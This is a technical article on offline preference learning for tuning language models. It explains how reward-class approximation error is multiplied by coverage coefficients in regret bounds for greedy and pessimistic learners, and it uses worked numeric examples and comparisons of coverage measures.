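# How coverage coefficients multiply reward approximation error in offline preference learning

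## Learning from recorded preferences when no candidate reward is right

Offline preference learning trains a decision rule from a fixed record of people's choices between alternatives. Its best-known use is tuning language models. Raters mark the better of two answers to the same request, and the developer uses many such marks to fit a numerical reward, then trains a model to give answers that earn a high reward. "Offline" means that the learner cannot go back to the raters with new answers. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work this way because human feedback is expensive and slow to collect. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point to clinical trials and online education, where trying a half-trained rule on real people could do harm.

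Many guarantees for offline preference learning, including the one Zhan and colleagues prove, assume that the true reward is among the functions the learner can fit. If it is not, even the best of these functions has an error that more data cannot remove. Upper bounds on how far the learned rule falls short of a good one then multiply this error by a factor that depends on how well the recorded preferences cover the answers in question. If the factor is large, even a small error can make the bound too large to be useful.

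### The one-step problem

In this single-turn setting, a prompt x is drawn from a fixed distribution, and a policy π draws a response a with probability π(a|x). The recorded responses all came from one policy, the data policy π_ref. Each prompt and response has a true reward r*(x,a), which the learner never observes directly. The learner has n recorded comparisons, each containing a prompt, two responses and a label for the response the rater preferred.

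The Bradley–Terry model relates recorded preferences to the reward r* by assuming that a rater prefers a to a′ with probability σ(r*(x,a) − r*(x,a′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The rater prefers a 50% of the time when the two rewards are equal and about 73% of the time when a's reward is one unit higher.

The reward class F is the set of reward functions the learner can fit. Zhan and colleagues start from the maximum-likelihood fit, the member of F under which the recorded choices are most probable. The learner then derives a policy from a fitted reward. The simplest is the greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest fitted reward at every prompt.

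The value of that policy is the average of the true reward r* over prompts and the policy's responses, and its regret is the value of a comparator policy minus its own value. The comparator is often the optimal policy π*, but it need not be. If the record contains almost no information about the optimal responses, an analyst may prefer to ask whether the learner matches some decent policy that the record does cover. Partly for this reason, Zhan and colleagues state their result for an arbitrary comparator, which they call the "target policy".

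A problem is realizable if r* belongs to F, and an agnostic analysis does not assume this. In practice, there is little reason to assume realizability, as *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), a paper on sequential recommendation-type problems, acknowledges before extending its regret bound to problems that are not realizable. For example, in one experiment in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) represent each response by 3,072 numbers from the last layer of a frozen language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and fit a typical small reward model, a weighted sum of those numbers. Three larger reward models stand in for the true reward, and no weighted sum is guaranteed to reproduce their scores.

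### Two errors in a fitted reward

Of all the functions in F, one comes closest to r* on the data. (There may be ties; they do not matter here.) Its remaining distance from r* is the approximation error ε₂, with

ε₂² = the minimum over f in F of E[(f(x,a) − r*(x,a))²],

where x follows the prompt distribution and a comes from π_ref. So ε₂ is a root-mean-square error, and it weights each response by how often the data policy produced it. Other analyses use ε∞, the largest error anywhere.

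With finitely many noisy records, the learner does not find this closest function exactly, and the resulting error is called estimation error. For least squares on numerical ratings with a finite class F, Lee and colleagues prove a bound that includes both approximation and estimation error. With one rated response per prompt, the mean squared error of the fit is, with high probability, at most 2ε₂² plus a term proportional to log|F|/n. The estimation term shrinks as n grows, but the approximation term, 2ε₂², does not depend on n.

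In a small invented example, a prompt asks for a summary, and the possible responses have one, two or three paragraphs. A two-paragraph response has a true reward of 1, and the others have a true reward of 0. The reward class contains only straight lines in the number of paragraphs, so none can rise and then fall. Most of the recorded responses have one or two paragraphs.

| Summary | Share of the record | True reward | Best straight-line score |
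|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 45% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Two paragraphs | 45% | 1 | 0.58 |
| Three paragraphs | 10% | 0 | 0.95 |

The scores in the last column are the least-squares fit with unlimited data, and ε₂ is about 0.44. More ratings would bring the learner's scores closer to these values of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.95, but no closer to the true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The greedy policy picks three paragraphs and has a regret of 1, the worst possible here. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons instead of ratings leads to the same choice. If both responses in a pair come from π_ref, pairs of one against two paragraphs are 4.5 times as common as pairs of two against three, so this fit also slopes upwards.

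The same problem can arise without any scarcity like that of the long summaries. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which no response is scarce. There are two prompts and two responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. The first response is better by 1/8 at both prompts, and the first prompt adds a bonus of 3/4 to the reward of either response. The data policy gives the better response a quarter of the time at the bonus prompt and three quarters of the time at the other. The worse response therefore appears mostly at the bonus prompt, and its average reward in the data is higher, 0.56 against 0.31.

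The class in this construction has two functions. The first orders the responses correctly but omits the bonus, and the second gives each response its average rating. Least squares selects the second with probability at least 1 − exp(−25n/288), where n is now the number of sampled prompts. This wrong choice becomes more likely with more data, with a probability above 99.9% at a hundred prompts, and the resulting regret is 1/8. The failure is specific to ratings, because comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the bonus. Comparisons do not solve the problem for the straight line in the summary example.

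### Coverage, and errors where the record is thin

A record covers a policy well if it contains plenty of the responses that the policy would give. The natural measure is a ratio: the probability of a response under the policy, divided by its probability under π_ref. For a policy that always gives one response π(x) to a prompt, the numerator is 1, and Lee and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as the average of the ratio over prompts,

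C(π) = E[1 / π_ref(π(x)|x)].

If a policy's response makes up half of the recorded responses at every prompt, C = 2. If it makes up one in a thousand, C = 1,000, and if the data policy never gives it, C is infinite. A large coefficient therefore means poor coverage, although the name suggests the opposite.

Low error on the recorded data is weak evidence of low error on rare responses, because a response with probability p and error e adds only p·e² to the mean squared error. If the root-mean-square error is ε₂, the error on that response can be as large as ε₂/√p.

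Suppose only one in a thousand summaries has three paragraphs, with the other two lengths sharing the rest equally. The best straight line now gives scores of about 0.00, 0.99 and 1.98. It fits the recorded data very well, with ε₂ down from 0.44 to 0.063. But its error on the three-paragraph summary is 1.98, about twice the gap between the best and worst true rewards and close to the upper bound of 0.063/√0.001 ≈ 1.99. Anyone who checked the model on fresh samples from the same data policy would see almost nothing wrong with it.

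The error would matter little if the learned policy also gave three-paragraph summaries only once in a thousand times. But the greedy policy picks the output with the highest score, which is where the line is furthest above the true reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern an error-regret mismatch and identifies its main source as the distribution shift caused by policy optimisation. The paper proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret even in the worst case. For any fixed test error, however, there are realistic data distributions on which the mismatch occurs, so no single threshold of test error is safe for every data set.

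The common remedy is pessimism. The learner subtracts a penalty for poor coverage from each policy's estimated reward and picks the policy with the highest result. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a learner avoids poorly covered choices even where their true value might be high.

### The typical bound

With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants, upper bounds in this field typically take the form

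regret ≲ √C · ε₂ + √(C · log|F| / n).

Regret is at most on the order of √C times the approximation error, plus √(C log|F|/n), where C is the coverage coefficient, |F| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of records. A larger class adds little estimation error, since doubling the number of candidates adds only 0.7 to log|F|. For an infinite class, such as all straight lines, another measure of size replaces log|F|. √C appears in both terms because both errors are averages over the record, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, going from the record to a policy's own responses multiplies the bound on each by the same factor.

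Suppose, using made-up but moderate numbers, that C is 100, ε₂ is 0.05 and log|F| is 20, which allows for nearly half a billion candidate functions. With ten thousand records, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0.45. With a million records, the second falls to 0.045, but the first is still 0.5, which is half of the reward scale. Improving the guarantee much further requires a richer reward class or better coverage.

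Lee and colleagues derive a bound of this form for a pessimistic learner that fits numerical ratings by least squares. They also show that no learner can improve on its order in the worst case. For a given level of coverage and a small enough ε₂, they construct problems in which, for any learner, some true reward makes the expected loss at least 1/48 of the same two-term sum. Results on a particular data set may be better. Zhan and colleagues work with recorded comparisons, but they assume that r* is in F. This makes ε₂ zero, so their bound has only a counterpart of the second term. Neither result covers recorded comparisons with an imperfect reward class.

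The formula so far does not specify which policies' coverage C measures. If C measures only the comparator's coverage, it is a single-policy multiplier, and a record of decent responses may be enough to keep it small. If C has to hold for every policy the learner could output, it is a uniform multiplier.

In the version of the summary example where long summaries are rarer, the comparator is the two-paragraph summary, C is just over 2, and √C·ε₂ is 0.09. The class also contains lines that rank the three-paragraph summary first, so a uniform multiplier has to be 1,000, which raises the same term to about 2. The greedy policy's regret is 1. As long summaries become rarer still, the 0.09 shrinks towards zero while the regret stays at 1, so the single-policy bound fails for the greedy policy whatever constant multiplies it. The uniform bound holds, but it is twice the largest possible regret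 and therefore too large to be useful to the developer. Zhan and colleagues remark that data covering the whole space of states and actions are rarely feasible in practice, so a learner that can achieve the smaller multiplier is worth considerable effort.

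## How error on the data becomes regret under greedy and pessimistic policies

The multiplier depends on how the learner turns its fitted reward into a policy. Lee and colleagues prove a regret bound with the uniform multiplier for the greedy policy and one with the single-policy multiplier for a pessimistic policy. Both follow from the same inequality, which bounds the error on another policy's responses in terms of the error on the recorded responses.

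In an example with one prompt and two responses, the data policy gives response a₁ 99% of the time and a₂ 1% of the time, and their true rewards are 0.5 and 0.4. The reward class contains only one function, which scores a₁ correctly at 0.5 but scores a₂ at 0.6. With only one function there is nothing to estimate, so all of the error is approximation error, and ε₂ = √(0.01 × 0.2²) = 0.02.

### From the record to another policy's responses

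Call the fitted reward f̂. Regret compares responses to the same prompt, so it does not matter if f̂ scores every response to a prompt too high by the same amount. Lee and colleagues remove such shifts by centring the error. At each prompt they subtract its average over the data policy's responses:

Δ(x,a) = f̂(x,a) − r*(x,a) − E[f̂(x,a′) − r*(x,a′)], where a′ comes from π_ref(·|x).

Let γ be the root-mean-square size of Δ on the data. γ is at most the root-mean-square error before centring, because a variance never exceeds the corresponding mean square. In the example, the average error is 0.002, so Δ is −0.002 for a₁ and 0.198 for a₂, and γ is about 0.0199.

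Now take any policy π that gives one response π(x) to each prompt. Its average centred error is E[Δ(x,π(x))], but γ describes Δ only on the record. To connect the two, give each recorded response a weight w, equal to 1/π_ref(π(x)|x) if it is the response that π would give and 0 otherwise. A response that the data policy gives one time in a hundred gets a weight of 100, which exactly makes up for its rarity. Hence

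E[Δ(x,π(x))] = E[w · Δ(x,a)],

where the right-hand side is an average over the record. Statisticians call this step a change of measure.

Because Δ averages to zero at every prompt, using w − 1 in place of w leaves the result unchanged. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of (w − 1) · Δ is at most the root-mean-square size of w − 1 times that of Δ, which is γ. The weight w has mean 1, and its square has mean C(π) = E[1/π_ref(π(x)|x)], so the mean of (w − 1)² is C(π) − 2 + 1 = C(π) − 1. This gives

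|E[Δ(x,π(x))]| ≤ γ√(C(π) − 1).

In the example, C is 100 for a₂ and about 1.01 for a₁, so the inequality allows errors of 0.198 and 0.002, which are exactly the centred errors. The bound is tight because, with one prompt and two responses, any error that averages to zero makes Cauchy–Schwarz an equality. In larger problems, some of the error will usually fall on responses that π never gives, which makes the inequality loose.

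Centring is what puts the −1 under the square root. For poorly covered policies this hardly matters, but for well covered ones it matters a good deal. For a₁, √C is 1.005 and √(C − 1) is 0.1005, a tenth of that. (If π randomises, the same steps replace C(π) − 1 with the chi-squared divergence of π from π_ref, which some alignment methods use as a penalty.)

### The greedy policy

Let π̂ be the policy the learner ends up with. Adding and subtracting fitted rewards splits its regret into three parts:

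regret = E[r*(x,π*(x)) − f̂(x,π*(x))] + E[f̂(x,π*(x)) − f̂(x,π̂(x))] + E[f̂(x,π̂(x)) − r*(x,π̂(x))].

Regret is the sum of three terms: the amount by which f̂ underrates the optimal policy, the fitted advantage of the optimal policy over the learned one, and the amount by which f̂ overrates the learned policy. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) uses the same split for sequential problems, and calls the overrating of the learned policy "spurious correlation" and the error at the optimal policy "intrinsic uncertainty". The correlation arises because the learner scores policies and chooses among them using the same data, and so tends to choose one whose score is too high.

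A greedy policy has the highest fitted reward at every prompt, so the fitted advantage of π* over it is zero or negative. Centring both errors adds the same constant to one that it subtracts from the other, and the inequality then gives

regret ≤ γ√(C(π*) − 1) + γ√(C(π̂) − 1).

In the example, this bound is 0.002 + 0.198 = 0.2. The greedy policy picks a₂, and its regret is 0.1. The bound is 0.1 higher than the regret because it omits the margin by which f̂ scores a₂ above the optimal action.

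The trouble is C(π̂), which nobody knows before the fit and which greedy choice does nothing to keep small. A guarantee given in advance therefore needs a uniform coefficient. Lee and colleagues collect, for each prompt x, all the responses that at least one function in F ranks first. Call this set A_F(x). Their uniform coefficient is

C_F = E[max over a in A_F(x) of 1/π_ref(a|x)],

and their bound for the greedy policy is 2γ√(C_F − 1). In the example C_F is 100 and the bound is 0.396.

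*Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) gives an older bound with a coarser multiplier. It bounds greedy regret by 2√(C · E[(f̂(x,a) − r*(x,a))²]), where C is the largest ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over all policies, prompts and responses. A single response that π_ref very rarely gives to one prompt can make C enormous, even if no function in the class ranks that response first.

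Lee and colleagues' greedy bound relies on an assumption that an imperfect reward class can violate. Their proof needs the optimal response π*(x) to be in A_F(x), which they ensure by assuming what they call weak realizability: r*(x,a) = f*(x,a) + b*(x) for some f* in F. This means F contains a function that gives the correct reward difference between any two responses to the same prompt, and so ranks π*(x) first, even if it misses a bonus that depends only on the prompt. A class of straight lines contains no such function when the reward rises and then falls.

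The bound can fail if the example is changed so that the true reward of a₂ is 0.6 and its fitted score is 0.4, with γ unchanged. The only function in the class now ranks a₁ first, so A_F contains only a₁, C_F is 1.01, and the formula gives 0.004. The greedy policy picks a₁, and its regret is 0.1, about 25 times that value. Including π*(x) in the maximum even when no function in F ranks it first fixes the problem. The coefficient becomes 100, and the bound of 0.396 holds. Using a separate coefficient for each policy gives a tighter bound, γ√(C_F − 1) + γ√(C(π*) − 1), which is 0.2 here and does not require realizability.

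### How the penalty removes the learned policy's coverage

The pessimistic learner in the same proposition chooses the policy that maximises

E[f̂(x,π(x))] − γ√(C(π) − 1).

The penalty is the right-hand side of the inequality above, so the learner deducts from each policy the most by which f̂ could be overrating it. Write B(π) for this penalty, V(π) for the true value of π, and V̂(π) for its average fitted reward minus the average error on the record. The learner does not know that average error, but it is the same for all policies and does not affect the choice. The inequality now says that V̂(π) and V(π) differ by at most B(π), and the proof takes three steps:

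1. V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − B(π̂), because f̂ overrates π̂ by at most B(π̂).
2. V̂(π̂) − B(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − B(π*), because the learner chose π̂ to maximise this difference.
3. V̂(π*) − B(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2B(π*), because f̂ underrates π* by at most B(π*).

Together they give regret ≤ 2B(π*) = 2γ√(C(π*) − 1). The learned policy may be overrated by up to B(π̂), which depends on its coverage. The learner has already subtracted exactly that amount from its objective, so the term cancels and the only coverage left in the bound is the comparator's.

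The learned policy can still choose a rare response. In the original example, a fitted score of 0.7 for a₂ would overcome the penalty, and the learner would pick a₂ even though it makes up only 1% of the data. That choice would be correct, because with γ at 0.0199 the true reward of a₂ could not be lower than that of a₁.

None of the steps requires r* to be in F, even weakly, or uses the optimality of π*. Any policy that gives one response per prompt can replace π*, and the bound holds for all such policies at once. Jiang and Xie likewise describe pessimism as a way of competing with any policy that the data cover well. Because the bound holds for all these policies, it is still useful when the data cover π* badly. The regret is then at most V(π*) − V(π) + 2γ√(C(π) − 1), for whichever policy π makes this sum smallest.

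The table applies both rules to the example. In every row, the true reward and fitted score of a₁ are both 0.5, γ is 0.0199, and the coefficient in the greedy bound includes π*.

| Error in the fitted score | True a₂ | Fitted a₂ | Greedy regret | Greedy bound | Pessimistic regret | Pessimistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ overrated | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.396 | 0 | 0.004 |
| a₂ underrated, ranked second | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.396 | 0.1 | 0.396 |
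| a₂ underrated, ranked first | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.396 | 0.3 | 0.396 |

When f̂ overrates a₂, the penalised scores are 0.498 for a₁ and 0.402 for a₂, so the pessimistic policy correctly chooses a₁. The two bounds differ by a factor of 99. Lee and colleagues generalise this example. If a₂ has probability 1/C at every prompt and a₁ is always better, the uniform coefficient is C and the comparator's is C/(C − 1), so the ratio of the two bounds is C − 1. They add that a learner which always gives a₁ would be optimal in this case. A developer with such a record could do as well by imitating its most common responses, without fitting a reward.

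When a₂ is the better response and f̂ ranks it second, the pessimistic policy has as much regret as the greedy one. The comparator is now the rare response, so C(π*) is 100 and the single-policy bound is no smaller than the uniform one. Comparing the learner with a₁ first, then adding the 0.1 by which a₂ beats a₁, gives a better guarantee of 0.004 + 0.1 = 0.104, close to the actual regret. Pessimism can't remove the 0.1 because it never makes a rare response more attractive.

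The last row is an argument against pessimism. Its fitted scores are identical to those in the first row, so a learner given only f̂ and γ cannot distinguish the two. If a₁ is worth 0.5, those scores imply that a₂ could be worth anything from 0.4 to 0.8. Picking a₂ risks a regret of 0.1, and picking a₁ risks 0.3. To limit its worst-case regret against the optimal policy, a learner should pick a₂ here, as the greedy policy does. Jiang and Xie illustrate the same conflict with a bandit example in which the policy with the best guaranteed return does not have the smallest worst-case regret. Pessimism instead ensures that the learned policy is not much worse than any policy the recorded data cover well. That seems the right aim when the recorded responses are already decent and a bad answer would be harmful.

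### Penalising responses or whole policies

Textbooks usually introduce pessimism with a simpler rule. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one situation and a fixed list of actions, or arms, each with an unknown mean reward. The learner estimates each arm's mean from the data, subtracts a margin for uncertainty to get a lower confidence bound, and picks the arm with the highest bound. The comparator always pulls the best arm, so its coverage ratio is one divided by that arm's share of the data.

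The error in this problem comes from chance. As Jiang and Xie explain, an arm with very few samples can have the highest average by luck, even if the data contain many samples of another arm with a high reward. Each arm has its own average, so there is no approximation error, and enough samples of every arm remove the chance error. In the two-response example, however, f̂ would give a₂ the same wrong score even after a million records.

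*False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the general requirement for penalties on individual actions. A penalty U is valid if, with high probability, the estimate at every state and action is off by at most U. Regret is then at most twice the penalty averaged over the optimal policy's choices. In the one-step problem, this bound follows from the same three steps as before. According to the paper, the remaining difficulty is finding a valid penalty that is small enough.

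Approximation error makes this harder. Because γ is an average over prompts, the error can be far larger at some prompts than at others. Setting a penalty that is valid for every response would require knowing which prompts have the larger errors. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by penalising whole policies, for which the average is enough.

However, the learner can no longer treat each prompt separately, because the square root in the penalty couples them. The search is still manageable because, for any positive u, √u is the smallest value of (u/t + t)/2 over positive t. For a fixed t, the best policy picks the response at each prompt that maximises f̂(x,a) − λ/π_ref(a|x), with λ = γ/(2t). The learner can try different values of t and keep the policy with the highest value of the original objective. With few responses per prompt, this takes little more computation than greedy choice.

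### What the learner has to know

The single-policy bound is useful only if the data cover some good comparator, which is a serious restriction for long texts. If a language model gives each of 100 tokens (pieces of words) a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and a policy that always returns that same text for a given prompt has a C of about 10³⁰. Comparators for language models therefore have to spread their probability over many texts.

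The penalty also has to differ between policies. If a learner knows only the uniform coefficient and subtracts 2γ√(C_F − 1) from every policy's estimated value, the ranking doesn't change and the learner still chooses the greedy policy. To gain from pessimism, the learner must know which policies the data covers better than others.

The learner needs π_ref to compute the penalty, as Lee and colleagues point out. A developer who sampled the responses from a language model and still has the model can compute their probabilities. If the responses came from people, or from several models in unrecorded proportions, the developer has to estimate the probabilities, which is hardest for rare responses. Suppose the learner in the first row of the table estimates that a₂ makes up 10% of the data instead of the true 1%. Its penalty for a₂ falls from 0.198 to 0.06, and it picks a₂ with a regret of 0.1.

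The penalty also requires a value for γ, the radius that scales it. For least squares on ratings, Lee and colleagues take γ from their bound on the mean squared error, which includes the term 2ε₂². Because r* is unobserved, the value for ε₂ has to come from prior knowledge. Lee and colleagues note that a worst-case value is available but may be much too crude.

A crude bound on ε₂ can make the fitted reward irrelevant. If all scores and rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε₂ is at most 1, and a learner that assumes ε₂ = 1 has a radius of at least √2. Suppose two responses to a prompt have probabilities of 80% and 20%. Their penalties then differ by at least 2.1, which is more than any possible difference in score, so the learner gives the more common response whatever the ratings were.

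Even a perfectly chosen radius does not guarantee a useful bound. With unlimited data, γ is at most ε₂, so for the earlier values of C = 100 and ε₂ = 0.05, the bound 2γ√(C − 1) can be as large as 0.995, which is almost the whole reward scale. The order-of-magnitude formula leaves out the factor of 2 and gives about 0.5, which would still be a weak guarantee.

### A penalty that is too small

Since γ is hard to know, a learner may well use a smaller radius g. The proof shows what this costs. The learner now maximises V̂(π) − g√(C(π) − 1), while the fitted value of π̂ can still be too high by γ√(C(π̂) − 1). The penalty covers only part of that, so

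V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − g√(C(π̂) − 1) − (γ − g)√(C(π̂) − 1).

Because π̂ maximises the learner's objective, V̂(π̂) − g√(C(π̂) − 1) is at least V̂(π*) − g√(C(π*) − 1). And V̂(π*) is at least V(π*) − γ√(C(π*) − 1). Putting these together gives

regret ≤ (γ + g)√(C(π*) − 1) + (γ − g)√(C(π̂) − 1).

When g = γ, the learned policy's coverage coefficient C(π̂) drops out, leaving the pessimistic bound. Setting g = 0 gives the greedy bound. For values in between, C(π̂) multiplies the part of the error that the penalty leaves out, so any guarantee made before π̂ is known must again allow for the worst policy the learner could choose.

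In the example, when f̂ overrates a₂, the learner needs a radius above about 0.0102 to pick a₁. With g = 0.01, half of the true γ, the penalised scores are 0.499 for a₁ and 0.5005 for a₂, so the learner picks a₂. Its regret is 0.1, and the formula gives 0.1015, which is only slightly above that.

Such a radius would probably come from accounting only for estimation error. Suppose a learner sets g = 1/√n, where n is the number of records. With 2,500 records, g is 0.02 and the learner correctly picks a₁. With 10,000 or more, g is at most 0.01 and the learner wrongly picks a₂, because the extra data have shrunk the penalty too far to prevent it.

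Lee, Tucker and colleagues analyse a learner of this kind. Their reward class consists of weighted sums of d known features. The learner fits the weights by regularised least squares and subtracts a penalty of order √(d/n) from each response's score. The penalty is larger when the data contain little variation in that response's features. Their regret bound has an estimation term that depends only on how well the data cover the comparator. But the bound also includes the average approximation error on the comparator's responses and on the learned policy's own responses, and no penalty offsets either error.

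Converting the error on the learned policy's responses into an error on the data takes the same change of measure as before, which brings back a factor of about √C(π̂). A learner's estimation error can therefore be multiplied by the single-policy coefficient while its approximation error is still multiplied by the uniform one. This is easy to miss because much of the theory of pessimism assumes there is no approximation error. Lee, Tucker and colleagues make this point about earlier work, and mention one analysis that allows for approximation error but requires knowing its size in advance.

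A radius that is too large is less harmful. If g exceeds γ, the term with C(π̂) in the formula is zero or negative, and the regret is at most (γ + g)√(C(π*) − 1). This bound grows with g, but the only coverage coefficient in it is the comparator's. When γ is uncertain, it is therefore safer to set g too high than too low, as long as g is not so large that the fitted reward no longer affects the choice of policy.

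With numerical ratings, the developer can get a safe value for the radius from held-out data. The mean squared difference between f̂ and fresh ratings of the data policy's responses equals the mean squared error of f̂ plus the variance of the noise in the ratings. Its square root is therefore at least γ, apart from sampling error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and γ is 0.02, the radius is about 0.2 and the regret bound is about five and a half times as large as with a radius of exactly γ. The developer could estimate the noise variance and subtract it by having several raters score the same response.

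Enlarging the reward class can also make the approximation error negligible. But a larger class has more estimation error and may need better coverage, so the learner would have to use the data to choose a class. Ideally, its regret would be close to the best of the regret bounds for the individual classes, where each bound accounts for approximation error, estimation error and coverage of the comparator. Lee, Tucker and colleagues prove that no learner can always achieve this. For any factor, however large, they construct a nested sequence of classes and a lopsided data set on which every learner's expected regret is at least that factor times the best bound.

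The result concerns specially constructed classes, so it does not rule out good choices in ordinary problems. Lee, Tucker and colleagues also show that the task is feasible if the learner gives up one of the three aims. For instance, the learner can fit each class on one part of the data, keep the fit with the smallest squared error on the rest, and follow the resulting greedy policy. In their synthetic test, only 30 of 100 features affected the reward, and the candidate classes used the first 15, 20, 30, 50, 75 or all 100 features. Choosing by held-out error eventually came close to the best class, and with little data it beat a more elaborate method. But this procedure's guarantee multiplies both approximation and estimation error by the square root of the worst-case ratio over all policies, so the learner gives up the single-policy multiplier.

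## Density ratios, feature coverage and class-restricted coefficients

The coefficient C(π) used so far is an average of 1/π_ref over the responses a policy would give. Many papers use other coefficients, and some are far smaller for the same policy and data. For example, if only one recorded summary in a thousand has three paragraphs, C is 1,000 for a policy that always writes three, but a coefficient designed for straight-line rewards is 9.9. Replacing C with 9.9 makes √C·ε₂ equal to 0.2, but the fitted line is wrong by 1.98 on the three-paragraph summary. The smaller coefficient would be safe if the true reward were a straight line.

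The table defines four coefficients for a single policy π. Here w(x,a) is the ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x), E_π is an average over π's responses, E_ref is an average over the recorded responses, and φ(x,a) is a list of numerical features. The uniform version of each coefficient is its maximum over every policy the learner could output.

| Coefficient | Definition | What a small value requires of the record | Value for three paragraphs |
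|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | maximum of w | Every response π gives is reasonably common, at every prompt | 1,000 |
| Average ratio | E_ref[w²] | The same, except at a few prompts | 1,000 |
| Feature coverage | maximum over v of E_π[(vᵀφ)²] / E_ref[(vᵀφ)²] | Enough variation along every feature direction π uses | 9.9 |
| Class-restricted ratio | maximum over f, g in F of E_π[(f − g)²] / E_ref[(f − g)²] | Any two candidate rewards that differ under π also differ on the record | 9.9 |

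### Ratios of probabilities

Theoretical work most often uses the largest ratio. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it for the optimal policy and notes that a value near 1 means the record is close to expert data. The uniform version requires a much more exploratory record. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the maximum over a chosen class of policies and defines "coverability" as the smallest value any data distribution can achieve for that class. If the class can pick any of K responses to a prompt, this value is K, because every data distribution gives some response a probability of 1/K or less.

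The average ratio is C(π) or, if π randomises, one plus the chi-squared divergence. It never exceeds the largest ratio and can be far below it. Suppose π's response has a recorded probability of 1/2 at 999 of 1,000 prompts and 1/10,000 at the remaining prompt. The largest ratio is then 10,000, but the average is only about 12. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the chi-squared version as a tight measure of coverage, especially compared with the largest ratio.

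Neither ratio is easy to use when the comparator is the optimal policy, π*. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out that nobody can compute the coefficient exactly from data, because π* is unknown. Analysts must instead use approximate diagnostics, such as estimated density ratios and effective sample sizes.

Both ratios can also be infinite when actions are continuous. If the recorded doses of a drug follow a normal distribution, any exact dose has probability zero, so a policy that always gives the same dose has an infinite ratio. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) proves this for every deterministic policy when no single recorded action has positive probability. Yet if the drug's effect is linear in the dose, records of other doses still help estimate the effect of that dose.

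### Features and function classes

Feature coverage uses the structure of a linear reward class, which contains weighted sums θᵀφ(x,a). The error of one such sum relative to another is their difference, which is also a weighted sum, vᵀφ. The coefficient is the largest factor by which the mean square of any such error can grow from the recorded responses to π's. *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (2023) calls it the relative condition number. If Σ = E_ref[φφᵀ] is the second-moment matrix of the recorded features and π always gives a response with features u, the coefficient is uᵀΣ⁻¹u.

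For the drug, suppose the features are 1 and the dose, and the recorded doses are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. A policy that always gives a dose of 2 has a feature coverage of 1 + 2² = 5, although its density ratio is infinite. The same calculation gives 9.9 for three-paragraph summaries. The record has enough one- and two-paragraph summaries to estimate the slope of a line.

*Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) proves that feature coverage is never worse than density coverage. This is true if density coverage is measured by the largest ratio, because no squared error can grow by more than max w, but not if it is measured by the average ratio. When each prompt-response pair has its own feature, feature coverage equals the largest ratio. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the largest ratio was 10,000 and the average was 12.

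This is because feature coverage, as defined in the table, limits the mean squared error under π, whereas the average ratio limits the mean signed error, in which overrated and underrated responses cancel. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) draws the same distinction for sequential problems and uses the signed coefficient because it is sharper. Regret is a difference of average rewards, so a bound on signed error is enough to bound it. The signed form of feature coverage is φ_πᵀΣ⁻¹φ_π, where φ_π is the average feature vector under π. This form never exceeds the average ratio or the relative condition number.

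The class-restricted ratio extends feature coverage to reward classes that are not linear, such as neural networks. When the class consists of all weighted sums of fixed features, the ratio equals feature coverage. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) uses a version that compares pairs of functions on the recorded samples and on the optimal policy's choices. With d linear features, this version is at most d/c, where the constant c is larger when the record covers the optimal policy's features better. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) gives an example in which the largest density ratio and the regret bound based on it are infinite, while a measure that accounts for the policy class gives a tight bound.

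### When the true reward is outside the class

Let f° be the function in F closest to r* on the data. The error of a fitted reward f̂ has two parts:

r* − f̂ = (r* − f°) + (f° − f̂).

The estimation error is the difference between two functions in F, so the class-restricted ratio limits how much it grows under π. The approximation error need not have this form if r* is outside F. A class-restricted coefficient can therefore replace C in the estimation term, but not in the approximation term √C·ε₂.

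In the extreme case, the class has only one function, so no two candidates can disagree. The class-restricted ratio is then 0/0, which *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* and similar papers count as 0. By this measure, any dataset covers every policy perfectly, even if the function is wrong. In the earlier two-response example, the single function overrated the rare response by 0.2.

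Zhan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing each candidate with r* itself. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, restate their coefficient for prompts and responses. For a candidate r, let

D_r(x,a,a′) = [r*(x,a) − r*(x,a′)] − [r(x,a) − r(x,a′)],

which is the amount by which r underrates a relative to a′. With a chosen baseline policy π₀, the coefficient is

K(π) = the maximum over r in F of E[D_r(x,a,a′)] / √(E_data[D_r(x,a,a′)²]),

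or 0 if that is negative. In the numerator, a comes from π and a′ from π₀, and in the denominator both come from the recorded pairs. K multiplies the error directly, without a square root. If π₀ is the distribution of the second response in each recorded pair, K is at most the square root of the largest ratio between π and the distribution of the first. This holds whether or not r* is in F, and for linear classes that contain r*, Zhan and colleagues show that K is at most the signed form of feature coverage, on the same square-root scale.

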